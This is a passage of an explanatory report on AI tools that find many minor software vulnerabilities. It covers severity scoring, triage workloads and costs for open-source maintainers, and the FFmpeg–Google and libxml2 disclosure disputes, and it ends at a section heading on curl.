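# AI tools that find many minor software vulnerabilities: help or overload for defenders

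## How software flaws are rated, reported and repaired, and what is in dispute

AI tools that search software for security flaws came into wide use in 2025 and 2026. They read a program's code, flag places where an attacker might get in, and often supply a test that demonstrates the flaw and a draft repair. Companies run the tools on their own products. AI developers, security firms and independent researchers also run them on open-source software, whose code anyone may read and volunteers often maintain. Many of the flaws the tools find are real but minor. People still have to check everything the tools flag, repair the real flaws and get the repairs onto the computers that need them. Security specialists disagree about whether the extra findings help or overwhelm the people who do this work.

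The main public list of known flaws gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025, according to *SoK*, a survey of the evidence on AI in this field (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026). Under 3% of the 2026 entries name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool, so AI's share of the growth is unknown.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

A bug is any mistake in software, and a vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, advice from an industry foundation for open-source security, says a vulnerability compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. A calendar that prints the wrong weekday has a bug but not a vulnerability, while a login page that accepts any password has both. Even a sensible suggestion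 for making code sturdier is neither a bug nor a vulnerability.

Minor findings tend to sit close to this line. In an invented example, two volunteers maintain Minithumb, a small library that desktop photo programs use to make preview pictures. One of the image formats it reads has been obsolete for decades. A file in that format begins with the number of colours in its palette, and Minithumb does not check that number. If the number is 200 but the palette contains only 16 colours, the library reads past the end of the palette into memory that holds other data. The photo program then crashes, and the user has to reopen it.

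### From discovery to triage

Until recently, the main automatic tools for finding flaws were fuzzers and static analysers. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and watches for crashes. It would catch the Minithumb flaw if it happened to produce a file with the wrong palette number, and that file would then prove the flaw exists. But a fuzzer can run a faulty line many times without supplying the values that make it fail. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Launches Project Glasswing* describes how an AI model found a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times.

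A static analyser checks code against rules without running the program. One rule might be "warn wherever a length read from a file is used in a memory operation without a check". The analyser would probably flag the palette line, along with many harmless lines where the check happens elsewhere in the code.

An AI scanner works more like a human reviewer. It reads the code together with the comments and documentation, so it can infer what the programmer intended. In Minithumb, it might find a comment saying that the calling function has already checked the palette size, look at every caller, and find one that doesn't check. It can then build a reproducer (here, a damaged image file), run the library on it, see the crash and draft a patch. It can also use a fuzzer. It can make its own kind of error by misjudging which inputs an attacker could control. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude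 models, began offering open-source projects free scans in October 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that a project's maintainers can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile.

Finding a flaw takes the finder computing and working time, but reporting it takes little more than a private message to the address in the project's security policy. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then gives the maintainers time to release a fix before publishing any details. OpenSSF lists several norms for this waiting period, from 14 days at most on a mailing list for Linux distributors to 90 days at Google. The secrecy makes sense only if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that others rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities in a year.

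The next step is triage, which means deciding whether a report is real, whether it describes a vulnerability, how serious it is and who should repair it. Minithumb's volunteers look for earlier reports of the same flaw, open the damaged file, confirm the crash, and read the surrounding code to see whether an attacker could do more than cause a crash. They may conclude that the library is working as intended, that the report describes an ordinary bug or a feature request, or that the vulnerability is genuine. Large projects may have security specialists for this work. In a project with one to five maintainers, OpenSSF expects the maintainers to do it themselves, and they are often unpaid.

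A good reproducer, which is code or steps that trigger the flaw, saves engineers much of the work. Much of the internet relies on the OpenSSL Corporation's encryption library. Pogorelec quotes the corporation's Anton Arapov as saying that, among the reports Anthropic sent there, one with a working exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it at once. The exploit shows that the flaw is real, but judging how much harm it could do takes someone who knows how people use the library.

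### Severity and the likelihood of attack

Severity is a rating of the harm a vulnerability could do. The usual scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and belongs to FIRST, a non-profit body for security teams. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores up to 3.9 low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 to 10 critical.

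Version 3.1 of the system, still in wide use, computes the base score from a fixed formula, and for a flaw like Minithumb's the formula adds two parts. The first part reflects how easy the attack is:

8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 ≈ 1.83

The factors after the constant describe an attack that works through a file on the victim's own machine, poses no special difficulty, needs no account, and requires the victim to open the file. The second part reflects the damage, and a partial loss of availability gives 6.42 × 0.22 ≈ 1.41. The sum of the two parts, rounded up, is 3.3, which is low.

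Now suppose the finder had pictured a website that makes previews of files that strangers upload, where one bad file takes the whole service down. The attack then comes over the network, needs no help from a victim and causes a total loss of availability, so the same formula gives the unchanged code a score of 7.5, which is high. An AI tool or a person that assumes the worst setting can therefore give a small flaw a high severity rating, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its scanner's reports can overstate severity.

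The formula does not include attackers' actual behaviour. Version 4.0 replaced it with expert judgement, but the experts also ranked severity. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that they compared 270 groups of vulnerability types in pairs, and that a method borrowed from chess ratings turned their answers into a ranking. The guide calls the base score a "reasonable worst case" and warns against using it alone to assess risk. Further metrics can adjust the score for known attacks and for the reader's own systems, but the reader has to fill these in because maintainers and public databases typically supply only the base score.

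Attackers use only a small share of recorded vulnerabilities. How likely they are to use a particular one depends on factors outside the code, such as how many machines run the software, what an intruder would gain, whether someone has published an exploit, and whether there is an easier way in. A critical flaw in a program that three laboratories use may never interest an attacker, while a medium-severity one in a popular web server may draw attacks within days.

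### Patch, release and installation

The fix for Minithumb is one line of code that compares the promised number of colours with the number supplied. The volunteers write it themselves or adapt the finder's draft, then test it against old pictures to check that legitimate files still open. They do this in private, since an attacker who saw the change could work out the flaw. OpenSSF notes that GitHub's private workspaces for security fixes cannot run a project's automatic tests, so the volunteers run the tests on their own computers. Small patches sometimes fail. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

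While they work, the volunteers request a CVE number. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the international public list of known vulnerabilities, and authorised organisations issue its numbers. A project without that authority can apply for free to MITRE, the non-profit that administers the list. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) set no minimum severity for vulnerabilities that will become public, and an issuer who is still unsure after an honest effort should assign a number anyway. Minithumb's crash therefore goes on the same list as the flaws that let criminals into hospital computer systems. The entry must appear within 72 hours of the announcement.

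The volunteers finish their part on release day, when they publish the new version and an advisory. The makers of each photo program that contains Minithumb then test and ship their own update with the new version. Companies decide how urgent that update is, try it out and install it at their own expense, while home users install it with a click or ignore it. According to Lbath and colleagues, a company may need more than six months to get a fix for client software onto 90% of its machines. During those months, attackers can learn about the flaw by comparing the old code with the published fix.

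AI has cut the cost of finding flaws more than the cost of any other stage. It also helps with later stages. Anthropic's commercial scanner, *Claude Security*, drafts a patch for each finding it has validated, but a person must approve each patch before it ships. Funding is uneven across the stages. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and a new fund of $35 million in credits for using Claude. The credits can pay for a model to scan, check and patch code, but not for volunteers' time.

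### The two positions

People who want every flaw found argue that leaving a flaw unexamined protects nobody, because attackers can find it with the same tools. Lbath and colleagues found that models anyone can download trail the best closed models by about eight months on twelve security benchmarks. One downloadable model, GLM 5.3, built complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to selected partners. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed period of secrecy ended.

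On this view, the old bugs were always there, and defenders now have the means to look for them, which they previously lacked the time to do. Defenders also have an advantage over attackers because they can fix the code for everyone who updates. Supporters of this view argue that low severity does not justify waiting, since attackers combine flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's model chained several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine. Anthropic hopes for "a permanent advantage for defenders". The public record does not yet show attackers speeding up. Among flaws that attackers used soon after publication, the median time from CVE entry to official listing as exploited has stayed at two to five days every year since 2022, though Lbath and colleagues caution that the catalogues may miss some of what attackers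 do.

The opposing argument is that maintainers have limited time and must spend some of it on a report before they can tell that the flaw is minor. They can discard a slop report, an AI-written account of a flaw that does not exist, once they recognize it, but an accurate report of even a trivial flaw obliges them to patch, test, announce and release. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, on the change from slop to a flood of mostly better reports: "I'm spending hours per day on this now." This leaves less time for fixing serious flaws or making design changes that would prevent whole classes of them.

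Anthropic's own figures give some support to the view that these tools overload defenders. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. If a company of that size cannot review everything its scanner finds, a project run by two volunteers is even less likely to keep up with such reports. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the information page for the free scans, says that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and that the service is only for projects that keep up with verified reports of serious vulnerabilities.

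### Whether findings are true, whether they matter and whether anyone can act

The dispute mixes three questions, so the two sides often argue about different things. One question is whether the findings are true. The usual measure is the true positive rate, the share of checked findings that reviewers judge to be real, which depends on what counts as real. When penetration testers (specialists who test systems by attacking them) assessed 97 findings from an early version of Anthropic's scanner, 85 met the company's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid. The true positive rate is therefore 99% if duplicates count as real and 88% if they do not. The scanner had rated all 97 findings high or critical, so the test is only weak evidence of its accuracy on minor ones.

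How much a true finding matters depends on how severe the flaw is and how likely it is to be exploited, and a tool's true positive rate measures neither. Minithumb's crash is real, but it matters only a little to people who open old pictures and a good deal more to anyone who has put the library behind a public upload page without telling the maintainers.

Defenders' ability to act on a report depends on who receives it and in what form. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that send findings to outside maintainers. Maintainers had fixed between 5 and 26% of the findings sent in bulk, and between 58 and 94% of those that the finders had selected and prepared individually. Bulk reporting also had a low fix rate in a fuzzing project that predates AI scanners. The programmes also differed in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of what they reported, so the gap in fix rates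 cannot be attributed entirely to how the reports were sent. Three software vendors that scanned their own code, and had their own staff to repair it, shipped many times more fixes than before.

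## When extra findings help a team and when they overload it

An AI scan can cost a few hundred dollars and leave work worth hundreds of times as much. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* describes a scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The company had a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, run basic security checks. Seven hours and $315 later it had 3,560 findings. It assumed that a security engineer costs $72 an hour and needs 30 minutes to read a finding, trace the code and decide whether the problem is real:

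3,560 findings × 0.5 hours = 1,780 hours

1,780 hours × $72 ≈ $128,000

One engineer would need about 44 working weeks before repairing anything. Stenberg (2026) quoted this example to an audience of network engineers in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*.

Contrast Security sells tools that monitor applications while they run, and its article recommends that approach, so it benefits if scanning looks expensive. The half hour per finding is an assumption, and few teams would check all 3,560 findings. The scan rated 1,000 of them high, and checking only those would take 500 hours and cost $36,000. But limiting the work this way makes sense only if the ratings are reliable. The company's engineers investigated two of the findings rated critical, and neither was a vulnerability. In a later test on a smaller application, the same kind of scan gave very different scores to pieces of code that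 worked identically.

A more thorough scan, with a separate AI agent for each class of flaw, produced better findings. From a partial run, the company estimated that scanning the whole application this way would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in computing, or $65,000 to $150,000 with labour included. The total is about the same as before, but labour falls from $128,000 to roughly $22,000 to $43,000. That shift matters a great deal to volunteers who receive a stranger's findings, because the stranger pays for the computing and they do the checking, though it may not matter to a company that scans its own code.

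### Which costs AI has lowered

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, divide the cost of getting from a suspicion to a released fix into five terms:

C_total = C_G + C_V + C_I + C_R + C_T

| Term | Work it covers | Effect of AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| C_G, generating | Reading code and producing candidate findings | Much cheaper |
| C_V, validating | Reproducing each candidate, removing false ones and duplicates | Cheaper when the tool supplies a working test |
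| C_I, proving impact | Showing what an attacker could do with the flaw | Cheaper to draft, but still needs expert judgement |
| C_R, packaging the repair | Writing the patch, the tests and the explanation | Cheaper to draft, but still needs checking |
| C_T, receiving | Prioritising, reviewing, disclosing and releasing | Least changed |

The $315 scan generated candidate vulnerabilities very cheaply, but verifying them took an enormous amount of work. That work grows with the number of candidates, true or false, so a more accurate scanner reduces it by reporting fewer false ones. Handling the real vulnerabilities also takes more work as their number grows, and accuracy doesn't reduce that work. Even a scanner that made no mistakes could therefore overload maintainers with trivial flaws.

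Pesoli and colleagues want whoever runs the scanner to pay for validation and a draft repair before contacting the maintainers. They would judge a scanning campaign by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time. Their equations are an accounting framework, and few of the numbers needed to fill it in are public. For one batch of 112 reports that Anthropic sent to Mozilla, they could only guess that validation took half an hour to two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, which gives a total cost of $5,600 to $56,000.

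### Ten reports a week and time for eight

Measuring the problem in money understates it for a team that cannot hire. If such a team works 40 hours a week in total and spends five hours on each report, from first reading to released fix, it can handle eight reports a week. If it receives six, one of them serious, it has time to spare. If someone then runs an AI scanner on its code and sends four more reports every week, all accurate but minor, the team receives two more each week than it can handle.

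The team has time to handle two of the four extra reports each week, which makes the software a little safer. The other two join a backlog, which reaches 104 reports after a year. If the team handles eight reports a week in order of arrival, a new report then waits 104 ÷ 8 = 13 weeks before anyone opens it. The weekly serious report, which the team used to deal with within days, waits just as long, so users are worse off even though the scanner has made no mistakes.

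If the team takes serious reports first, it handles the one serious report each week as soon as it arrives and still has time for seven of the nine minor ones. The backlog still reaches 104, but every report in it is minor. A new minor report waits 104 ÷ 7, or about 15 weeks, while a serious one waits no longer than it did before the team had the scanner. The scanner clearly helps if one of the four extra reports each week is serious, because the team then repairs two serious flaws a week instead of one.

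The overload may also be temporary. If the scanner runs out of old flaws after six months, the backlog will be 52, and the team can clear it in another six months because it has spare capacity to handle two a week. How soon a scanner runs out depends on how fast the programmers add new flaws.

### The price of telling serious from minor

The second order works only if the team can tell quickly which reports are serious. If the first look takes one of the five hours, ten first looks take ten hours. In the remaining 30, the team can finish seven and a half reports, half a report fewer than it would without sorting. If the first look takes three hours, the team finishes only five reports a week, and the backlog after a year is 260. If it takes four hours, sorting fills the entire week.

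At some projects, assessing a vulnerability report takes longer than fixing the flaw. According to Stenberg, curl's team needs hours to days to assess a security report, but the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. By the time such a team knows how serious a flaw is, it has already done most of the work, so postponing the fix saves little time.

The way security teams built their queues also makes sorting slow. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, describes the principle behind the queues at Bugcrowd, a bug bounty platform he helped to build: never dismiss a real vulnerability. Investigating a false report takes an hour, but dismissing a true one leaves the flaw in place and may drive away the researcher who found it, and the next person to find it may not report it. So a skilled person investigated every plausible report, which was manageable while plausible but wrong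 reports were rare.

Ellis gives figures from a talk about Microsoft's queue. Submissions have risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needs at least an hour to confirm that a reported flaw doesn't exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has fallen to 24%. At 24%, Microsoft still spends at least 2,400 hours a month on these reports, the working time of about 15 people. At the old volume of roughly 1,000 reports a month, even the peak rate of 42% would have taken about 420 hours, at an hour per report. Ellis still regards limits on who may submit reports as a stopgap, because a flaw is a risk whoever finds it. He would rather change how teams process the reports they receive.

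A language model could review findings first, but it may overrate their severity. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight models 240 bug bounty reports on which the vendor and the researcher had already agreed a severity score. The best combination of model and prompt chose the right level for just under half of them. Answering "medium" every time would have been right for 39%. Every combination overrated at least 45% of the reports, and when the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity reports. This is partly because one plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, while a low score requires reason to think no such route exists, which reports seldom give. The eight are old models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and current ones may do better. But Feng, Li and Zhang also tried a frontier model on a few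 reports, and it made the same kind of error. It inferred a complete account takeover, which the report had never claimed, from the fact that a user could change an email address without a password.

Overrating minor reports does limited damage while volumes are low. The imaginary team can handle eight urgent reports a week, so it has room for the one serious report, six overrated minor ones and one more. With 30 reports a week, three of them serious, a model that overrated half of the minor ones would put 16 or 17 reports on the urgent pile, and the serious ones would be back in a growing queue. Underrating a serious report does harm at any volume, because the report then waits for months on the minor pile.

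Bug reports take less work to sort when they include better evidence. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects, covering ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Where AI had helped to reproduce the bug, the odds that maintainers confirmed it were 2.25 times as high. AI help with writing the report made no such difference. Maintainers still had to run the reproducers, and they rejected 23.5% of those made with AI, compared with 5.1% of the others.

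### A formula for triage under overload

In the queue above, overload makes reports wait but does not affect how well the team sorts them. Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models a team whose judgement also suffers:

Q = 1 / (1 + γ(L − 1)⁺)

Q is the quality of triage, where 1 means that overload does no harm and values nearer 0 mean that dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. L is the load, the number of actionable reports that arrive divided by the number the team can triage in the same time. The raised plus sign turns a negative value into zero, so Q is 1 whenever L is below 1. γ (gamma) sets how steeply quality falls once L exceeds 1.

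For the team with ten reports a week and time for eight, L = 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. If γ is 1, then Q = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If γ is 4, then Q is 0.5. The model divides a system's exposure to attack by Q, so the two extra reports raise exposure by 25% when γ is 1 and double it when γ is 4.

Faghani assumed this formula for its simplicity and ran it on simulated companies, without fitting γ to any real team's records. The formula also leaves out false alarms, since L counts only actionable reports. A team overwhelmed by 3,560 mostly worthless findings could therefore have a low L and a perfect Q.

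Public records do not yet show the longer delays that overload should cause. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a disclosure programme that gives vendors 120 days to fix a flaw. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. However, that median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so an increase in neglected reports would not affect it.

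### Serious-first order at Apache and Mozilla

Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, tested reordering on 2,000 issues from the volunteer projects of the Apache Software Foundation and 2,000 bugs from Mozilla, which makes Firefox. He kept each project's or component's measured capacity the same, put the most severe items first, and recalculated how long the critical ones would have stayed open. They would have stayed open 227 fewer days at Apache and 59 fewer days at Mozilla.

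None of these projects actually handled its issues in the new order. The replay assumes that an hour spent on a minor issue would have been just as useful on a critical one. It also accepts the trackers' severity labels, so it shows the gain for a team that already knows which issues are serious and leaves out the work of finding out. Most of the items in these general issue trackers were presumably ordinary bugs. The Mozilla sample spans only 31 days, and Stucke treats another estimate from it as a rough indication.

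The Apache gain from reordering would also come mainly from the few critical issues that stayed open for years. Half of the critical issues there were closed within 17 days, but those few raised the average to 265 days. Apache had plenty of room for improvement because its priority labels predicted which issues would be handled quickly about as well as a coin toss. Severity predicted speed much better at Red Hat, which has a formal process for security fixes.

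As in the ten-and-eight example, reordering does not change the total backlog. About 94% of Apache's issues arrived in queues that were taking in work at least as fast as they finished it. Stucke therefore also modelled reserving a fixed share of working time for critical issues, which made up 14.8% of the total. With 19.7% of capacity set aside, the modelled average wait was 640 days, compared with the actual 265. With 25.4% it was 137.5 days, and with 35.5% it was 46.7. The smallest share fails because it leaves almost no slack. Work arrives in bunches and some repairs take very long, so a queue that runs close to capacity builds up a long backlog even when the team can keep up on average. The example leaves this out by assuming a steady ten a week, and a real team would be in trouble before its arrivals reached eight.

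Spare time helps only if the people who have it also know the code. In a model where each project could spend at most a quarter of its capacity on critical issues, Apache projects could handle only 49.5% of them on their own. Lending staff between projects that already shared contributors raised the figure at Qt, which makes a toolkit for building applications, from 12.8% to 98.1%. At the database maker MariaDB, every project had a potential helper, but the helpers had no spare time, so the figure stayed at 14.2%.

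## FFmpeg and Google: who should repair an obscure flaw

In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for SMUSH, a video format that the game company LucasArts used in the 1990s. Volunteers write almost all of FFmpeg, which plays and converts video inside many other programs, including Chrome, Firefox and VLC. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) quotes complaints that FFmpeg's developers posted on X in late October. They described their repair as a patch for the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. They also asked whether companies worth trillions should use AI to find flaws in "people's hobby code" and then leave volunteers to fix them.

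The developers also used the phrase "CVE slop". Slop reports usually describe flaws that don't exist, but the flaw Big Sleep found was real, and the developers fixed it. They objected that a rich company had found a flaw almost nobody would encounter, set a deadline for it, and sent neither a patch nor money.

### What the flaw was and who could reach it

The posts fit CVE-2025-59734, a flaw in the same decoder, though they could refer to a related flaw there. Google credits Big Sleep with finding CVE-2025-59734. A SMUSH file can include instructions to store a picture and show it again later. If the file gave an invalid size for that picture, FFmpeg stopped decoding it but stored it anyway. When FFmpeg later followed the instruction to show the picture again, it released the memory holding the picture but kept using the old address, and eventually wrote four bytes there. Programmers call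 this a use-after-free. Those four bytes can damage the records that track free memory, which may crash the program. Skilled attackers can sometimes use such damage to take control of the program.

Hardly anyone plays *Rebel Assault II*, but an attacker could also target people who don't, because FFmpeg works out a file's format from its contents, whatever the file is called. Google wrote in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) that the flaw "can be triggered just by probing whether a file has the sanm format" (SANM is FFmpeg's name for the decoder). An attacker could rename a damaged SMUSH animation holiday.mp4 and upload it to a website that makes previews of its users' videos, even if the site's owner had never heard of the format.

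People who ran a recent, complete copy of FFmpeg on files from strangers were the most exposed. Google lists versions from 7.1.1 up to, but not including, 8.0 as affected and treats the rest as safe, so the mistake may have been fairly new even though the format was 30 years old. Standard builds of FFmpeg include the decoder, but a company could have avoided the flaw by building FFmpeg without that format. A site that converted videos in an isolated process would probably have lost little more than that process.

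Specialists disagreed on how bad the flaw was. Google scored it 8.7 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale, just short of critical, while TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* called it "medium-impact". Google's score assumes serious harm to the confidentiality and integrity of data and none to availability. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, judged nearly the reverse, and its *CVE-2025-59734* names a crash as the highest threat. Its analysts also mistook SANM, a LucasArts video format, for "Scaleable Adaptive Network Management". Both companies assumed the attacker was on the victim's local network, although a damaged video can arrive from anywhere. Correcting that assumption would, if anything, raise Google's score.

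The US cybersecurity agency CISA reviewed the entry two days after its publication in October 2025. It recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not easily automate an attack, but it rated the possible technical damage as total. The high rating also made work for the volunteers who run an add-on package collection for Red Hat's Linux. Roy (2025) opened a high-priority ticket for the collection's FFmpeg package, *CVE-2025-59734 ffmpeg*, and the volunteers then had to find out whether their version had the flaw.

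### A repair in one evening

FFmpeg's developers repaired the flaw about ten weeks before the public quarrel. In *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack*, Niedermayer (2025) proposed three patches on 21 August 2025 that changed 30 lines of one file and credited Big Sleep. The report came with damaged files that triggered the flaw, and he named three of them. He wrote that the original LucasArts decoder apparently "uses the frame buffers in very strange ways" and that FFmpeg's version seemed to imitate it. In *avcodec/sanm*, Lauss (2025) then wrote a different fix for the first of those files, and the project accepted it less than four hours after Niedermayer opened his proposal.

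This repair was small for people who knew the decoder. A patch from Google would have saved them some of their evening, but they would still have had to check it against the odd behaviour of a 30-year-old format. Even the patch by Niedermayer, an experienced FFmpeg developer, was not the version that was merged. The burden comes from having many such reports, each of which needs someone with that knowledge.

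Google and FFmpeg had worked this way for more than a decade. When Google's engineers began fuzzing FFmpeg, they contacted Niedermayer, who submitted the first fix in January 2012. Google (2014) described several dozen rounds of fuzzing over the next two years, most of which produced fewer crashes than the one before. Evidently, fewer old bugs were left for the fuzzers to find, though an AI agent can find others that they missed.

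### Google's early announcements

A policy that Google had introduced that summer made the deadline more contentious. Its security team Project Zero already published the details of a flaw after 90 days or, if users could get a fix within that time, 30 days after the fix. In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial in which it would also make each report's existence public within about a week of sending it (Willis, 2025). The same policy applied to Big Sleep's reports.

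An early announcement contains very little. One entry in *Reporting Transparency* (2025), the list Google Project Zero kept for the trial, gives Microsoft as the recipient, Windows as the product, 17 July as the report date and 15 October as the deadline. It does not describe the flaw or include code to trigger it.

Willis wanted to shorten what he called the "upstream patch gap", the delay between an upstream project finishing a fix and the makers of products that contain its code delivering that fix to users. Those makers may not know that they need it. In the Minithumb example, the makers of photo programs would learn within a week that somebody had reported a flaw in the library, and could ask the two volunteers when to expect a new version.

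As Rudra presents it, FFmpeg objects that the 90 days run whether or not anyone has written a patch. The announcement also makes it public that volunteers know of a flaw they haven't repaired. Google had published an answer to this kind of complaint before the quarrel. Willis conceded that the policy might create "unwelcome noise and attention" for vendors with no downstream products, where nobody else can help. He thought such vendors were now a minority among the recipients of Project Zero's reports, and that having one consistent rule was worth the inconvenience to them. He also expected the public to take the existence of flaws calmly.

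Many downstream products use FFmpeg, so it is among the projects the policy was meant to help. But the policy assumes that the upstream project can produce the fix and that the delay comes afterwards. When the upstream volunteers are the bottleneck, an announcement can put pressure on them without bringing help, because outsiders cannot repair a flaw whose details are secret.

Willis said the announcements would not help attackers because Google withholds anything that would materially help them find the flaw. This is convincing for Windows, where the product's name barely narrows the search, but less so for a small library. An attacker who learns that Minithumb has an unrepaired flaw can scan all of its code with an AI tool for very little money.

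### Who owes the repair

Nobody could compel FFmpeg's volunteers to fix the decoder, since open-source licences typically supply software without any warranty. The volunteers face moral pressure instead, because many people depend on their work and would suffer from an attack. That gives users a reason to want the flaw repaired, but it does not explain why the volunteers should do the work.

Google differs from an independent researcher because it also uses FFmpeg, in YouTube and Chrome, so it gains from the repair as well as from the publicity for its AI. It could also write patches. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites Google's statement that its CodeMender agent contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects between April and October 2025, some of them in projects with millions of lines of code. FFmpeg's demand for a patch was therefore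 reasonable, at least when directed at Google. Requiring a patch from every finder would be harder to defend, since it would silence people who can spot a flaw but cannot repair it.

Companies that process strangers' videos can disable obscure formats, which is easier than repairing the flaws in their decoders. FFmpeg can hardly do that for everyone, because its developers want it "to play every video file ever made", but a preview service doesn't need to support every format. If it switches off the SMUSH decoder, it avoids this flaw and any undiscovered ones in the same code, and volunteers don't have to do any work.

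By late 2026 there was no clear public sign that the dispute had led Google to fund FFmpeg or change the early-announcement policy. FFmpeg did receive $100,000 from India's FLOSS/fund, as Rudra's outlet had reported by mid-November 2025. Other companies began testing ways to check AI findings before maintainers see them, including GitHub and Microsoft in a 2026 pilot.

### libxml2: treating security reports as ordinary bugs

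A few months before FFmpeg's complaint, Nick Wellnhofer, the maintainer of libxml2, had stopped accepting deadlines altogether. libxml2 reads XML, a common format for structured data, and Apple, Google and Microsoft all use it. Wellnhofer was an unpaid volunteer who spent several hours a week on security reports. Brockmeier (2025), in *Libxml2's "no security embargoes" policy*, recounts that a researcher from the firm Positive Technologies filed three reports on 7 May 2025. One described a crash and asked for a CVE number and an expected patch date, but offered no patch. Wellnhofer had already fixed about 100 similar bugs and did not consider them critical to security. Brockmeier does not suggest that AI found the bugs in the three reports.

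The next day Wellnhofer announced that he would treat security flaws like any other bug, publishing each report on arrival and leaving maintainers to fix it when they had time. He dismissed most of the secrecy around security as "theater" and argued that libxml2 had never been good enough to use in browsers and operating systems. He said the companies that put it there should improve it or replace it. Brockmeier puts total donations to the project at about $11,000, including $10,000 from Google. Google's donation had apparently been enough to bring Wellnhofer back to maintain the library through 2022, after he had stepped down for lack of funding.

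Michael Catanzaro, who contributes to GNOME, the desktop project that hosts libxml2, worried that attackers would exploit flaws published before they were fixed. He agreed with Wellnhofer that wealthy companies should provide maintainers, and accepted that if they didn't, flaws would become public before they were fixed, whatever the deadline.

Wellnhofer's policy made much more information public than Google's announcements do, so it had a better chance of attracting help. In June, Coopersmith (2025) told a security mailing list, in *5 security issues disclosed in libxml2*, that the project had disclosed five flaws before fixing them so that others could contribute. GNOME's *Libxml2 2.13.9 released* credits Michael Mann, rather than Wellnhofer, with fixing two of the five. This is modest evidence that openness can attract help, though attackers could also read the reports before the flaws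 were fixed.

It did not bring in enough to keep Wellnhofer. He had already given up libxslt, a sister library. In July, Coopersmith (2025) reported in *Re* that two of three outstanding flaws in libxslt had become public while it had no active maintainer. Wellnhofer later said that he would stop maintaining libxml2 in December, according to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*. The project's later security notice, quoted in the mailing-list thread *libxml2 video about its abandonment*, allows confidential reports again and advises against using the library on untrusted data, which is how web browsers use it.

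### How common the strain is

Complaints about AI-made submissions extend well beyond these two projects. In October 2026 the Linux Foundation's *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time* reported that 59% of maintainers, and 69% in projects with more than 50 contributors, had seen contributions grow since generative AI arrived. Respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests (proposed code changes) were low-quality AI output, and 31% in the large projects. Among maintainers of large projects, 64% said reviews now took longer and 63% were concerned about burnout, a larger share than were concerned about the quality of contributions.

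The survey had 234 respondents, but Rudra (2026) points out in *Red Hat Funded a Report* that the slop figure is based on estimates from only 111 of them. The foundation recruited people through its own newsletters and social media and through partners such as Red Hat, which sponsored the work. Maintainers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The questions about slop concerned code contributions, so the 25% figure doesn't show what share of vulnerability reports are false, let alone how many are accurate but minor.

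AI slop may already be declining in some places. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that the number of pull requests that maintainers flagged as slop rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers typically closed them within three days, often without giving a reason. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reported that curl had stopped receiving slop security reports by April 2026.

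Plausible vulnerability reports take longer to close, even when they describe no vulnerability. In *The AI driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after open-source software for running cloud services, gives the example of a tool that only an administrator can run. A report that the tool lets its user take administrator-level actions may be accurate, but it describes what the tool is meant to do, and a maintainer still has to investigate it before rejecting it.

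## curl: from false reports to accurate reports of minor flaws

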